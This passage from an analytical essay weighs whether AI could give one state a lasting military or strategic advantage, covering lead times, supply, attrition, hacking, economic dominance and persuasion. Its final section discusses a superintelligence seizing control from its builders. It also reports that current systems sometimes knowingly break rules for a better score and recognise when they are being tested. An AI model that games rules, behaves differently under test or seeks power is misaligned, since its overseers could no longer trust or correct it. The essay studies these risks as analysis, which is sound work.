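| Ordinary progress made in one year | 1 year | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| Leader's gain on its rival in that year | none | 0.8 years | 2.3 years |

If AI sped up only the research, less than a tenth of the nine-year lead would remain. Even instant research would at most double the overall pace, because the other steps would still take five years. If robots and better planning halved the time those steps take, about a quarter of the lead would remain.

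The leader would do better if it could trust its simulations instead of waiting for each generation to enter service. It could then start building after one year of fast research, with a design ten years ahead. That weapon would enter service five years later, and the rival would have its own version about 11 months after that. If both kept up this pace, the leader's weapons would stay nine years ahead, but only from the sixth year onwards. By then the rival would have had its own powerful AI for five years, and could have used that time to prepare countermeasures or attack first.

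To build the 30-year gap that Kokotajlo once imagined, the leader would need a head start of more than three years if it could rely on simulation, and about 37 years if each generation had to wait for the previous one. The leader would keep much more of a lead in software, because software needs no new factories.

### What AI would have to do to each limit

The defender would have AI too, though perhaps a worse one. Even a much weaker AI could help an army hide or copy a weapon, but it would be less useful for matching a rival's production.

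AI could overcome adaptation only if it both found and hit hidden forces before the enemy changed its habits. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay accepts that a swarm of AI drones might quickly defeat a modern infantry company, but questions whether the company would have stayed the same. Pimpale argues that rivals could start preparing because early superintelligence would probably develop weapons that people already foresee, such as better drones, before unimaginable ones. The defender's AI could then plan decoys and scatter the defender's forces, but it could do little about an attack that destroyed most of those forces on the first day.

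AI would prevent copying only if it kept secrets much better than people do or progressed so fast that stolen designs were always out of date. A rival's AI could break into networks and work out how captured weapons functioned, which is often easier than inventing them, but it could not steal a chip factory. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal warns that self-improving AI could leave countries such as Japan and India permanently behind if it keeps requiring huge amounts of energy, computing power and money. China is in a much stronger position to follow.

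Whether AI would remove the limits set by supply depends on where the extra strength comes from. In the earlier example based on Boulding's model, a country with a strength of 100 lost 0.1 per kilometre and had nothing left when it reached its rival's capital, 1,000 km away. If better machines made the country ten times as strong without using more supplies, it would arrive with a strength of 900 against the rival's 60. If it sent ten times as many ordinary machines, it would lose ten times as much strength on the way and again arrive with nothing. To overcome the limit, AI would therefore have to make weapons far more effective for each tonne of fuel and ammunition, or build them close to the war. The defender could also use AI to attack ports, trains and trucks, which would raise the attacker's losses.

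AI would remove the limit set by attrition only if it let the leader destroy enemy forces faster than enemy factories replaced them. In the earlier tank example, a side with 1,000 more tanks than its enemy could win only if each tank destroyed more than 0.2 enemy tanks a month, because the enemy was building 200 more a month. If AI-run factories let the enemy build 2,000 more a month, each tank would have to destroy more than two. Automated production on both sides would therefore restore the limit, as long as the leader could not bomb or hack the factories first.

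Political aims differ from the other limits because no invention can determine what a government wants. AI could make larger aims easier to achieve, for example by automating an occupation, which might tempt a government to pursue them. The inhabitants could also use AI to organise resistance and sabotage the machines. Conscience and public opinion might also restrain the leader. Pimpale recalls that some American officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower rejected the idea of such a war because "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

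### Lindsay's argument about data and judgement

Lindsay doubts that AI would work well in war, which all of these possibilities assume. He divides decisions into data, prediction, judgement and action, and argues that AI automates only prediction. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. People still have to supply good data and decide what to do with the answer, just as someone who knows the chance of rain still has to decide whether to take an umbrella, based on how much they mind getting wet.

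Companies can use AI successfully because laws, shared standards and stable markets give them reliable data and fairly clear goals. In war, enemies hide and lie, each campaign differs from the last, and politicians and generals disagree about what they want. Lindsay examines eight conditions, taken from Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, that make a task suitable for machine learning, and finds nearly all of them hard to meet in combat. They include large sets of past examples, clear feedback, little need for common sense, and a problem that does not change quickly. If AI sped up war, as some expect, conditions would change faster and an AI's training would go out of date sooner.

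Lindsay also draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only after people have used and repaired it. Programmers had flown to navy ships by helicopter to fix faults, and trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. The missile shield would have had to work the first time, in a war of 30 to 90 minutes, against decoys nobody had seen before.

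General-purpose agents weaken part of this argument. Lindsay wrote about narrow prediction systems soon after ChatGPT appeared, and he called general AI science fiction. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. Agents can now work through long problems using broad background knowledge, and they could repair faulty software during a battle. Some kinds of data are also less scarce than Lindsay expected. By the end of 2024, the Ukrainian system OCHI had collected about two million hours of drone video from the war with Russia. Developers can use this video to train targeting software.

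The rest of the argument is stronger. Naam found that agents do much worse on real tasks than forecasts predict, and the evidence comes from AI companies, which have excellent data and strong reasons to organise their work around AI. Armies at war should find it harder to use agents well. In the war with Iran, the missile that hit the school in Minab followed outdated coordinates, and better reasoning would have helped only if someone or something had checked them. A more capable agent might send a drone to check, but it would still have to deal with an enemy trying to deceive it and a government that had changed its aims halfway through the war.

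### Control without a major war

A state might gain a decisive strategic advantage without defeating any army. Pimpale defines such an advantage as the ability, and plausibly the will, to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. This is a much smaller task than conquest, and a state that did this for long enough could eventually dominate the rest. Pimpale lists cyberweapons, "industrial capture" and "social engineering" among the possible routes but has not yet assessed how likely they are to work.

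Hacking could extend the leader's advantage in AI, but by itself it is unlikely to make that advantage permanent. The leader could use cyberweapons to break into its rivals' data centres repeatedly and spoil their training runs. But to stay ahead it would have to keep succeeding for years, while its rivals disconnected their most important computers, kept backups and used their own AI to find security flaws. A rival that discovered the attacks might also respond by bombing the leader.

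Economic dominance would take longer to achieve but might last. Suppose the leading country starts with a quarter of the world's output and grows at 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows at 3%. It would have half the world's output in just under five years and 90% in about 14. It could then outspend all its rivals combined, or cut off countries that depended on its technology. Segal notes that AI companies could already withhold data, computing power or models from weaker states in a dispute over taxes.

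This calculation assumes the technology doesn't spread for 14 years, although trade would give other countries the money and opportunity to copy it. Wealth also doesn't guarantee that other countries will obey. Just after the Second World War, the United States had roughly half the world's industrial output and the only atomic bombs, but it still could not dictate to the Soviet Union. A 90% share would bring far more influence, but poorer countries could remain independent if they could feed and defend themselves.

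A leader could also try to change what other governments want. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which AI systems persuaded people better than human experts did. Open societies would be the easiest to influence, while a government that controls its media could block much of the persuasion. A leader could also offer a bargain. Pimpale suggests that an enforceable treaty to develop AI jointly would give the countries leading the project a shared decisive advantage without fighting.

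### Whether the winner would control its own AI

To escape these limits, a state would have to let AI run much of its research, its factories, its weapons and perhaps its police. The state would become less able to correct the AI as it handed over more of this work. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence with goals of its own might take control from the state that built it. Wanting resources that people also need would be enough motive, even without hatred. They add that governments are likely to ask for AI that seeks power on their behalf, which may make the problem worse.

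In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Current systems sometimes knowingly break rules to get a better score, and they can often tell when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. A government would therefore have difficulty finding out beforehand whether a superintelligence would rebel, though none of this shows that it would.

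Checking the AI properly takes time, and a country in a race may not want to wait. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, but writes that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up with the full potential pace. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and spends four of them on safety tests before letting its AI design weapons. If research is ten times as fast, the tests cut its lead in weapon designs from just over five years of research at the ordinary pace to a little over two. Skipping the tests would preserve the longer lead but increase the risk of losing control of the AI.

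The risk that a state's AI would stop obeying it also reduces what victory is worth. If the state had a 90% chance of winning, could keep 80% of the prize and had a 70% chance that its AI would keep obeying, it could expect about half the prize. If the AI did not obey, the state could also lose everything it had before the race began.
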